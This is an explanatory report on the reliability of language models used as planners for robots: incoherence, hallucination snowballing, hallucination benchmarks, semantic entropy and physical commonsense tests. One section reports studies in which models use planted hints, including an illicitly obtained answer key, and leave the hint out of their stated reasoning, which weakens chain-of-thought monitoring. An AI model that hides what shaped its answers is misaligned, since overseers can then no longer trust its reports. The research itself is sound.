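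Wording also changes answers, even at a temperature of 0. Song and colleagues review evidence that models respond differently to logically equivalent questions, give too much weight to whatever comes first, and make mistakes when a question includes irrelevant details. They attribute these effects partly to human biases in the training text and in the judgments used for post-training, and partly to a network design in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A planner might therefore choose a different cupboard if the scene description lists the cupboards in a different order.

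Suppose a model estimates the weight of a 10 kg box four times. If it answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 kg, the estimates have no bias and a variance of 16. If it answers 14 kg every time, they have a squared bias of 16 and no variance. Averaging gives the correct weight in the first case but still gives 14 kg in the second. In general, averaging $E$ independent estimates divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged.

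Whether a wording effect counts as bias or variance depends on whether the wording changes when the question is repeated. If a robot always uses the same template and that template raises its estimates, the effect is a bias that more runs won't remove. If the designer varies the wording, some of the effect becomes variance, which averaging can reduce.

When answers are not numbers, a majority vote can replace averaging. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 result in which voting over several chains of thought raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They add that voting helps with reasoning errors that vary from run to run, but not with missing knowledge, which produces the same wrong answer every time.

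### What changes the balance of bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* examines how incoherence, measured as the share of error due to variance, changes with the task and the model. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming repairs and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each question at least 30 times on the same model.

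Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the researchers worked with the probability that a model gives each option:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{D(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right option, $f$ is the forecast from one run, and $\bar f$ is the average forecast, obtained by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one 90 percent on half its runs and 10 percent on the other half. The average forecast is 50–50, and variance accounts for 42 percent of the error. The rest is bias, because the average forecast gives the right option only 50 percent. Variance's share grows as the two forecasts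 move further apart, and reaches about 70 percent when they are 99 and 1 percent.

Incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short runs of the same question. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Length may not be the cause, since an unusual mistake could make a run both longer and different from the others. Indeed, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

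Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model improves. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 12 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 25 percent. A larger model with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 50 percent but only a quarter of the total error.

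The researchers also tested averaging, with o4-mini on science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, up to 32, but bias did not change. They point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which usually cannot be undone. A robot's planner can estimate a box's weight 32 times before the arm moves, but it can carry out only one of its plans.

Three posts on the forum LessWrong dispute the conclusions drawn from these results. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper shifts between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the ordinary meaning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes. These objections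 apply most strongly to the paper's forecast about how very advanced AI will fail. Variance is a reasonable measure of incoherence across repeated answers to one question, but it cannot detect a plan that contradicts itself in the same way on every run.

### How an early error spreads through an answer

A model's earlier words become part of its input, so once it has written a mistake, the most likely continuation is often text that agrees with the mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 as proof, although that product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

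"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and the ChatGPT model of the time on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models committed to "yes" or "no" in the first token more than 95 percent of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, too little to trace a long route between cities, so the first word was partly a guess, which the model then justified in its explanation. GPT-4 got only 16.6 percent right, but every question within a topic had the same correct answer, so a habit of starting with the wrong word could push the score far below chance. When asked in a new session about the false claims in their explanations, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent as false and GPT-4 87 percent.

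Telling the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut error rates to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it could separately identify as false. Reasoning first prevents a premature verdict, but a false intermediate step can still cause errors in later steps.

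*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through learned associations: a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the link between the text so far and the wrong continuation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect directly with a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and at each turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that wrote a chain of thought at each turn were not affected.

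A later preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), measured the effect in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In a model with about 13 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the ratio was 1.71. To reduce the influence of hard topics, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the effect remained.

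The preprint's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable does not follow from these ratios. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74 percent for the smaller of the same two models and 29 percent for the larger. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives roughly 80 and 50 percent after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both cases. On one set of factual questions, the largest Qwen3 model began with 11 percent of its claims unsupported and ended at about 28 percent, by the preprint's estimate of the rise. The smallest went from 63 to about 72 percent. A long answer from a large model does deteriorate more in relative terms, so a user who checks only the opening will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

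Chakrabarti also compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. At the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty jumped, then halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The text had become predictable again, even though it was continuing from a false premise. Repeated sampling is therefore less effective at detecting later errors in the chain, because they produce less variation between samples. When Chakrabarti used the stronger model to steer the weaker one away from tokens with unusually large disagreement, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. This supports a causal role for the disagreement, but the method requires running a better model at every step.

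### Familiar associations and stated constraints

Some answers are wrong even though the model made no earlier mistake. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though they are given the information that the destination is a car wash, because the association between short distances and walking outweighs the need to bring the car.

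Hu and colleagues model this as a competition between two cues, a shortcut $s$ and the decisive cue $*$. Let $\pi$ be how often the training text pairs each cue with its usual kind of answer. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer satisfy approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} .$$

If the training text links short distances with walking nine times as often as it links car washes with bringing a car, the odds are at least about nine to one in favour of walking. The key assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not help the model choose between the cues. Hu and colleagues expect this to hold when the two cues rarely occur together in the training text. The assumption is strong because it rules out the reasoning that would solve the problem.

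One test gave models 500 everyday choices in which a tempting option broke a physical or practical constraint in the question. The other used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fitted both people except for one decisive fact, and the model had to name the right scientist. The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Scientists, less or no reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning | Everyday choices |
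|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 8.8 |

More reasoning helped two of the models a great deal and the others little or not at all. Two separate checks tested whether the models knew the decisive facts. Depending on the model and setting, a model passed both checks in 36 to 80 percent of the cases it had got wrong, and failed both in at most 5.5 percent. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only some of the errors. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 percent.

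These tests are better evidence that models fail to apply what they know than that word frequencies cause the failure. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what would happen if fame alone drove the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut lies in specific links, such as the link between a person and an award, which a general measure of fame would not capture.

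The results on the everyday questions are more worrying for robots, because the prompt already contained the constraint. Supplying a fact is sometimes enough, as with the scientists' profiles, but a planner can have "the tray is hot" in its scene description and still follow the usual routine for clearing a table. The error rates do not apply to household use, because Hu and colleagues designed every question to contain a trap.

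### Reasons that leave out what changed the answer

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer. Researchers usually cannot determine this by inspecting the network, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

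Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the option a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 percent of the chains of thought did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference between models.

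The rate depended on the type of hint and the judging method. Young's alternative method searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
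| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the expert's opinion probably arises because a chain can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. A chain that mentions the professor and then presents an independent-looking argument passes the word search, but a stricter judge may fail it. Young checked the methods against each other and not against human labels, so neither column is a settled rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent here, compared with 39 percent in the earlier study, probably in part because Young's hints were worded more explicitly. Some switches may also have been coincidences, because any added text can change an answer. Young set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation but not this effect.

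In a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers shown to users did. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn that the hint influenced it.

A model can use a hint without mentioning it in its reasoning, because the hint remains in the input while the model writes the answer and can affect the answer directly. Young reports that, in work by Chen and colleagues, rewarding models only for their final answers made them somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. When such training increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

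*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies each with a different argument. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether the red box is heavier than the blue one and when asked whether the blue one is heavier. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

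Baker and colleagues reply that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being a complete record. Reading it is worthwhile even if it mentions a dangerous intention only half the time. But the results above weaken the inference that a plan is sound because its stated reasons are sound. Suppose a user remarks that a box is probably empty, and the planner then chooses a one-handed lift and justifies it by the size of the box. An engineer can learn more by removing the remark and checking whether the plan changes than by rereading the justification.

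### Whether errors must compound

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting all $t$ steps right is $p^t$. At 99 percent per step, the chance of getting 50 steps right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 to claim that models that generate one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs.

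The same arithmetic has an encouraging side. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

For a 50 percent success rate, $H_s$ is about 69 steps at 99 percent per-step accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 percent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

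Real errors are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of how they build up, in which the failure probability at step $t$ is

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j \quad\text{and therefore}\quad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $\bar q$ is the failure rate after a correct history and $c$ is the influence of earlier errors. The paper does not fit these numbers to data. With illustrative values of 1 percent for $\bar q$ and 0.05 for $c$, the failure rate reaches about 11 percent by step 50, and the expected number of errors over the 50 steps is about 2.1, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent.

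The chance of a run with no errors is still 0.61, because snowballing cannot begin before the first error. Snowballing makes failed runs worse and harder to rescue. A flawless run becomes less likely when accuracy declines even with a correct history, and Sinha and colleagues found that too. In their running-total task, most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of those answering without a chain of thought got fewer than half the runs fully right by turn 15. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, far less text than the models can take in.

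Arbuzov and colleagues object to treating every token as equally risky. They divide an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which settle facts or logical steps, and the rest, which are nearly determined by what precedes them:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If every token had a 1 percent chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would almost never be correct. If only 20 tokens carry that risk and the others carry practically none, the answer has an 82 percent chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one test, but the concentration of risk in a few tokens explains why models can write long, accurate passages. In a plan of 50 actions that must all succeed, however, every action is a key step, so a 1 percent error rate per action leaves a 61 percent chance of success.

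A model can also improve its odds by correcting its errors. If it notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of them in time, its chance of success over 50 steps becomes $(1-0.01(1-r))^{50}$, which is 78 percent if it repairs half of them and 95 percent if it repairs nine in ten. Arbuzov and colleagues say that models routinely correct themselves in the middle of an answer, but they don't give a rate. GPT-4 recognized 87 percent of its own false claims in the snowballing study, but that figure can't be used for $r$, because the researchers had picked out each false claim and asked about it in a new session. Within the original answer, they saw GPT-4 admit and revise a mistake in only a limited number of cases.

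Models that reason before answering have improved since then. Sinha and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, answering without a chain of thought, failed at even four steps of their task in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Those results refute the claim that long tasks are out of reach in principle. But the task was adding numbers in a dictionary, where the model can freely redo a sum. A robot that has put a hot pan on a plastic tray may notice the error at the next camera image, too late to repair it, so for such steps $r$ is close to 0 however well the model reasons.

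## Measuring false and inconsistent answers in text

Text tests are cheap and cannot break anything, so an engineer or buyer can use them to screen a candidate model before connecting it to anything that moves. A workable screen has five steps:

1. Write questions about the intended job whose answers someone can check, and include some that have no answer.
2. Decide how many right answers one wrong answer cancels, and count abstentions separately from errors.
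3. Ask each question several times, each time in a new session, with the settings the robot will use.
4. Reword each question without changing its meaning, then change one fact that should change the answer.
5. Break long answers into single claims and check each claim against a source.

### Choosing the questions

A language model that plans kitchen tasks needs accurate information about which containers are oven-safe and which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Published tests include few questions like these, and a model may have been trained on them, so the tester should write new questions and keep them private. Publishing questions does not always distort scores, however. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 and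 differed by 0.2 points on average.

The tester also needs to ask about real things that the model barely knows. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 350 short questions to several models. Some were about artworks and research papers that the researchers had invented. Others used the same wording for real but obscure items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears often enough in the training text to prompt an answer, but not often enough to make it correct. A test that asks only about invented appliances will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is about real but uncommon ones.

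Some test questions should come with the document that answers them, because a robot's designer will often give the model a manual. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory claims even when they have the relevant text. The tester should score these questions separately from those that test memory, since a model may do well on one type and badly on the other.

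### Counting abstentions

Suppose models A and B receive the same 100 questions. A gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6. B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. Each score in the last three rows is the number of right answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong answers.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right, as a share of all questions | 57% | 45% |
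| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 39% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 27% |
| Score, penalty 0 | 57 | 45 |
| Score, penalty 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −54 | 0 |

A has higher accuracy and a higher score without a penalty, and B does better on every other measure. Their scores are equal when $57 - 37L = 45 - 15L$, which gives a penalty $L$ of about 0.55 per error. B is therefore the better choice if an error should cancel more than about half a right answer, as it usually should when the output moves a robot arm.

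B may still not be good enough. By the threshold formula of Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of 3 means that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 percent. B is right on exactly 75 percent of the questions it answers, so it scores the same as a model that declines every question.

With only 100 questions, chance also affects the results. If each model had answered its own random sample, the standard error would be about 7 points for the 12-point gap in accuracy and about 6 points for the 22-point gap in errors. The evidence that B makes fewer errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that A knows more.

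The fourth row of the table is the easiest to misread. A's 86 percent does not mean that 86 percent of its answers are false. It means that when A fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis calls this measure the *hallucination rate* and defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}} .$$

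The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If B correctly answered 30 of the 40 questions it had declined, it would have 75 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. It would make as many errors as before, but its rate would rise from 27 to 60 percent. The rate can also be very low for a model that gets almost nothing right. On an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. A model could reach that figure with 2 right answers, 1 wrong one and 97 abstentions.

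### Current scores for factual recall

The original *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above 0, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

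Similar scores could have different causes, and the difference matters for a robot. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's position mainly to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers every question once, from memory, without tools, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The leaders on the three measures are different:

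| Measure | Highest-ranked models |
|---|---|
| Net score (higher is better) | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Claude Fable 5.1 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so about 22 percent of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 percent right and less than 5 percent wrong. The two models' net scores are 8 points apart, but if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to 0. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy is below 49 percent.

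Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall index of model ability. Accuracy makes up 10 percent of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. Under this formula, B scores 8.1 of the 15 available points and A scores 6.4. A model that declined every question would still score 5.

The Next Web (2026), in a report on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gives the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent. The new rate is almost the same as Argon's, but the two can be meaningfully compared only if both tests use similar questions and divide by the same total.

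### Checking each claim against a source

Short questions with one right answer are easy to mark, but long answers are harder because one paragraph can mix true and false claims. HalluHard, the main test that Fan and colleagues built, tests long answers with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads each of the first two replies and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim.

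Software then extracts individual claims with their citations, searches the web for each cited source, and downloads the full text, including PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a language model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of the first three fields and checked at most five claims per reply. For programming, they used all 200 questions and marked the whole reply as a hallucination if it contained an invented software package, function or installation command.

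The rates, in percent, for the two models that the researchers tested most fully were as follows, first without web search and then with it:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

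Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate in the study. Search halved the model's average but made its programming replies slightly worse, and it did not improve GPT-5.2's answers to legal questions. GPT-5.2 with search did better on programming than Opus 4.5 with search, so someone choosing between the two for programming would pick the wrong one if they went by the average. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these rates are not current.

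The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the 30 percent as the share of "cases" in which Opus 4.5 went wrong. In three of the four fields, it is the share of individual claims. If 30 percent of claims failed independently, a reply with five claims would have an 83 percent chance of containing at least one failure. The rate also counts unsupported claims even when they are true, such as a correct statement attached to the wrong paper.

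Search reduced wrong references more reliably than unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share with content the source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Nearly all of that model's sources existed, so a tester who only checks whether links open would miss most of these failures. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the failures to PDFs, which the models could find but not open.

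Hallucination rates in the fields with citations rose from the first turn to the third. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first reply, depending on the model, appeared again later in the conversation. The rate fell in programming, probably because the follow-up requests were narrower, such as repairing one function instead of building a whole program. A robot with a long history of requests is closer to the fields with citations when its user keeps asking for new things, so the screen should include some long conversations.

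The amount of reasoning also affected the results, but not consistently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 with a little, 33.5 with a medium amount and 25.7 with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

The automatic judge can be wrong. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims by hand, which took them around ten hours. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdict on 97.0 percent of references and 87.9 percent of content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of content. Because the judge differed from the students on about one content verdict in eight, a difference of a few points between two models may come from the judge. Anyone who uses an automatic judge for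 a robot's manuals should have a person recheck a sample of its verdicts, including some of the claims it passed.

### Repeating and rewording

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right may know 80 of the answers and lack the other 20, or it may have an 80 percent chance of getting each question right. If the tester asks each question five times, in the first case the model gets the same 80 questions right on all five attempts. In the second, it gets only about 33 right on all five, because $0.8^5$ is about 0.33. AA-Omniscience uses a single run, which cannot distinguish the two cases. The tester should record how many questions the model got right on every attempt, alongside its average.

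These runs should use the same temperature the robot will use. Artificial Analysis sets it at 0 for models that do not reason before answering and generally at 0.6 for those that do. Fan and colleagues found that average hallucination rates changed little with temperature. Individual answers can still vary, since a model can make the same number of errors on different questions each time.

Repeating a question in identical wording misses errors that depend on the wording. A tester can ask "Can a gripper with a limit of 2 kg lift a pan that weighs 1.5 kg?" and then put the pan's weight first, give it in grams, or mention that the pan is red. The answer should change only when the tester raises the weight to 2.5 kg. A model that says yes to every version is consistent under rewording, and only the changed weight reveals the error. To test a planner in the same way, the tester can shuffle the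 order of the cupboards in the scene description and then remove one that the plan needs.

### Semantic entropy

Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare across runs, but a model can word the same free-form answer in many ways. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

The tester asks one question several times, say ten, at a temperature above 0. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "2 kg", "two kilograms" and "the limit is 2,000 g" belong together, while "3 kg" starts a new group. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

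$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The result is 0 bits if all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits if no two agree.

Suppose the question is how much a certain gripper can lift, and the model answers 2 kg five times, 3 kg three times and 5 kg twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is

$$0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 \text{ bits}.$$

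Now suppose all ten answers give 2 kg, each in different words. A program that compared the exact wording would count ten different answers and report an entropy of 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0. Grouping answers by meaning thus avoids counting differences in wording as uncertainty. However, the model that does the grouping may wrongly treat "at least 2 kg" and "at most 2 kg" as equivalent.

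The tester needs to choose an entropy threshold above which the system should abstain. The tester can set it by computing the entropy for questions with known answers and counting how many right and wrong answers each threshold would reject. A lower threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones, so the choice depends on the penalty for an error. If the model's developer reveals token probabilities, the tester can weight each of the ten answers by its probability instead of counting them equally.

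Other checks also compare a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. The safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment needed only two answers and abstained if they disagreed. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, is designed for long answers. It generates the passage several times and checks whether the other versions support each sentence of the first. Unlike a well-known date, an invented one will often change from one version to the next.

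In the previous section's terms, all these methods detect variance but not bias, so they miss an error that the model repeats every time. If the gripper's limit is 2 kg and the model answers 5 kg on all ten runs, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions wrong, giving scattered answers on 12 of them and the same wrong answer every time on the other 8. A perfect consistency check would remove the 12 and leave 88 answers, of which 8 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 20 percent to about 9 percent. A tester who took agreement as proof of correctness would put the remaining error rate at 0, and a robot would repeat the 8 errors in every home. Rewording the questions may expose a few of these errors, but finding the rest requires checking the answers against an outside source, such as the limit given in the gripper's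 manual.

### What a good text score leaves open

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, and none of its questions depend on the contents of a room. Only a test with real or simulated rooms can show whether a model that is cautious about rare facts is also cautious about common objects.

The gains from web search do not transfer to a robot either, because no document records whether the cupboard above the sink is open. The robot has to check with its camera, and a text test does not measure whether the model reads an image correctly.

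A published score applies only to the configuration tested. The leading entries on AA-Omniscience use settings such as "High" and "Max", which let a model reason at length. A robot that has to respond while someone is handing it a cup may need a faster setting or a smaller model that runs on board, and the tester would have to measure that version separately.

A poor text score is more informative than a good one. A model that invents load limits from memory should not be used to plan lifts from memory, however well it does elsewhere, although it might still work if given the manual. A model that gives the right limit in ten runs out of ten may still fail to apply it when planning. For example, it may correctly answer that a gripper with a 2 kg limit cannot lift a 3 kg pot, but when a user asks it to clear the stove, it may write a plan in which the gripper lifts the pot.

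## Testing what a model knows of physics and space

Researchers test whether a model can apply the physical facts it states by asking it what will happen in a given situation. It is hard to write questions that the model cannot answer from memory or from the wording alone.

### What text carries and what it leaves out

Text covers a lot of physics, including load limits, melting points, how levers work, and what fell in an accident and why, but people seldom write down what their readers can already see or assume. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this in 2013 as *reporting bias*, a mismatch between how often texts mention something and how often it occurs. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of grass, which is usually green, though writers rarely say so. The news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes,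 though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

People rarely write that a cup stayed where someone put it, but they are more likely to mention one that fell into the soup. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this kind of reporting bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that very large text-only models can overcome certain types of reporting bias, so "inherently" was too strong, at least for colour. Colour is a fairly easy case, however,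 because an object such as a banana has the same typical colour everywhere, and a large enough body of text will mention it.

### Textbook problems and objects in view

A textbook problem supplies the quantities that matter, and its chapter often indicates which law applies. To predict what an object in view will do, a model has to identify the quantities that matter, estimate them from the scene, and then calculate. A good score on textbook problems mainly reflects skill at calculation, so it is weak evidence that a model can make such predictions.

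Early tests of physical knowledge used only text. In PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, a model chose the better of two ways to do something practical, such as separating an egg yolk from the white. People got about 95 percent right and the best model about 77 percent. Later models have closed most of that gap. PROST (2021) had 18,736 questions built from 14 templates, and models often failed when a question swapped "most" for "least". On NEWTON (2023), GPT-4 scored about 50 percent on questions about the attributes of objects, compared with 84 percent for people. Developers rarely report PROST or NEWTON scores for current models, so progress on those two is hard to judge.

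High scores on old tests are also hard to interpret because models may have seen the questions in training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched training corpora for published test questions and found that commonsense tests such as ARC and OpenbookQA tended to have more of their questions in the corpora than newer mathematics and programming tests did.

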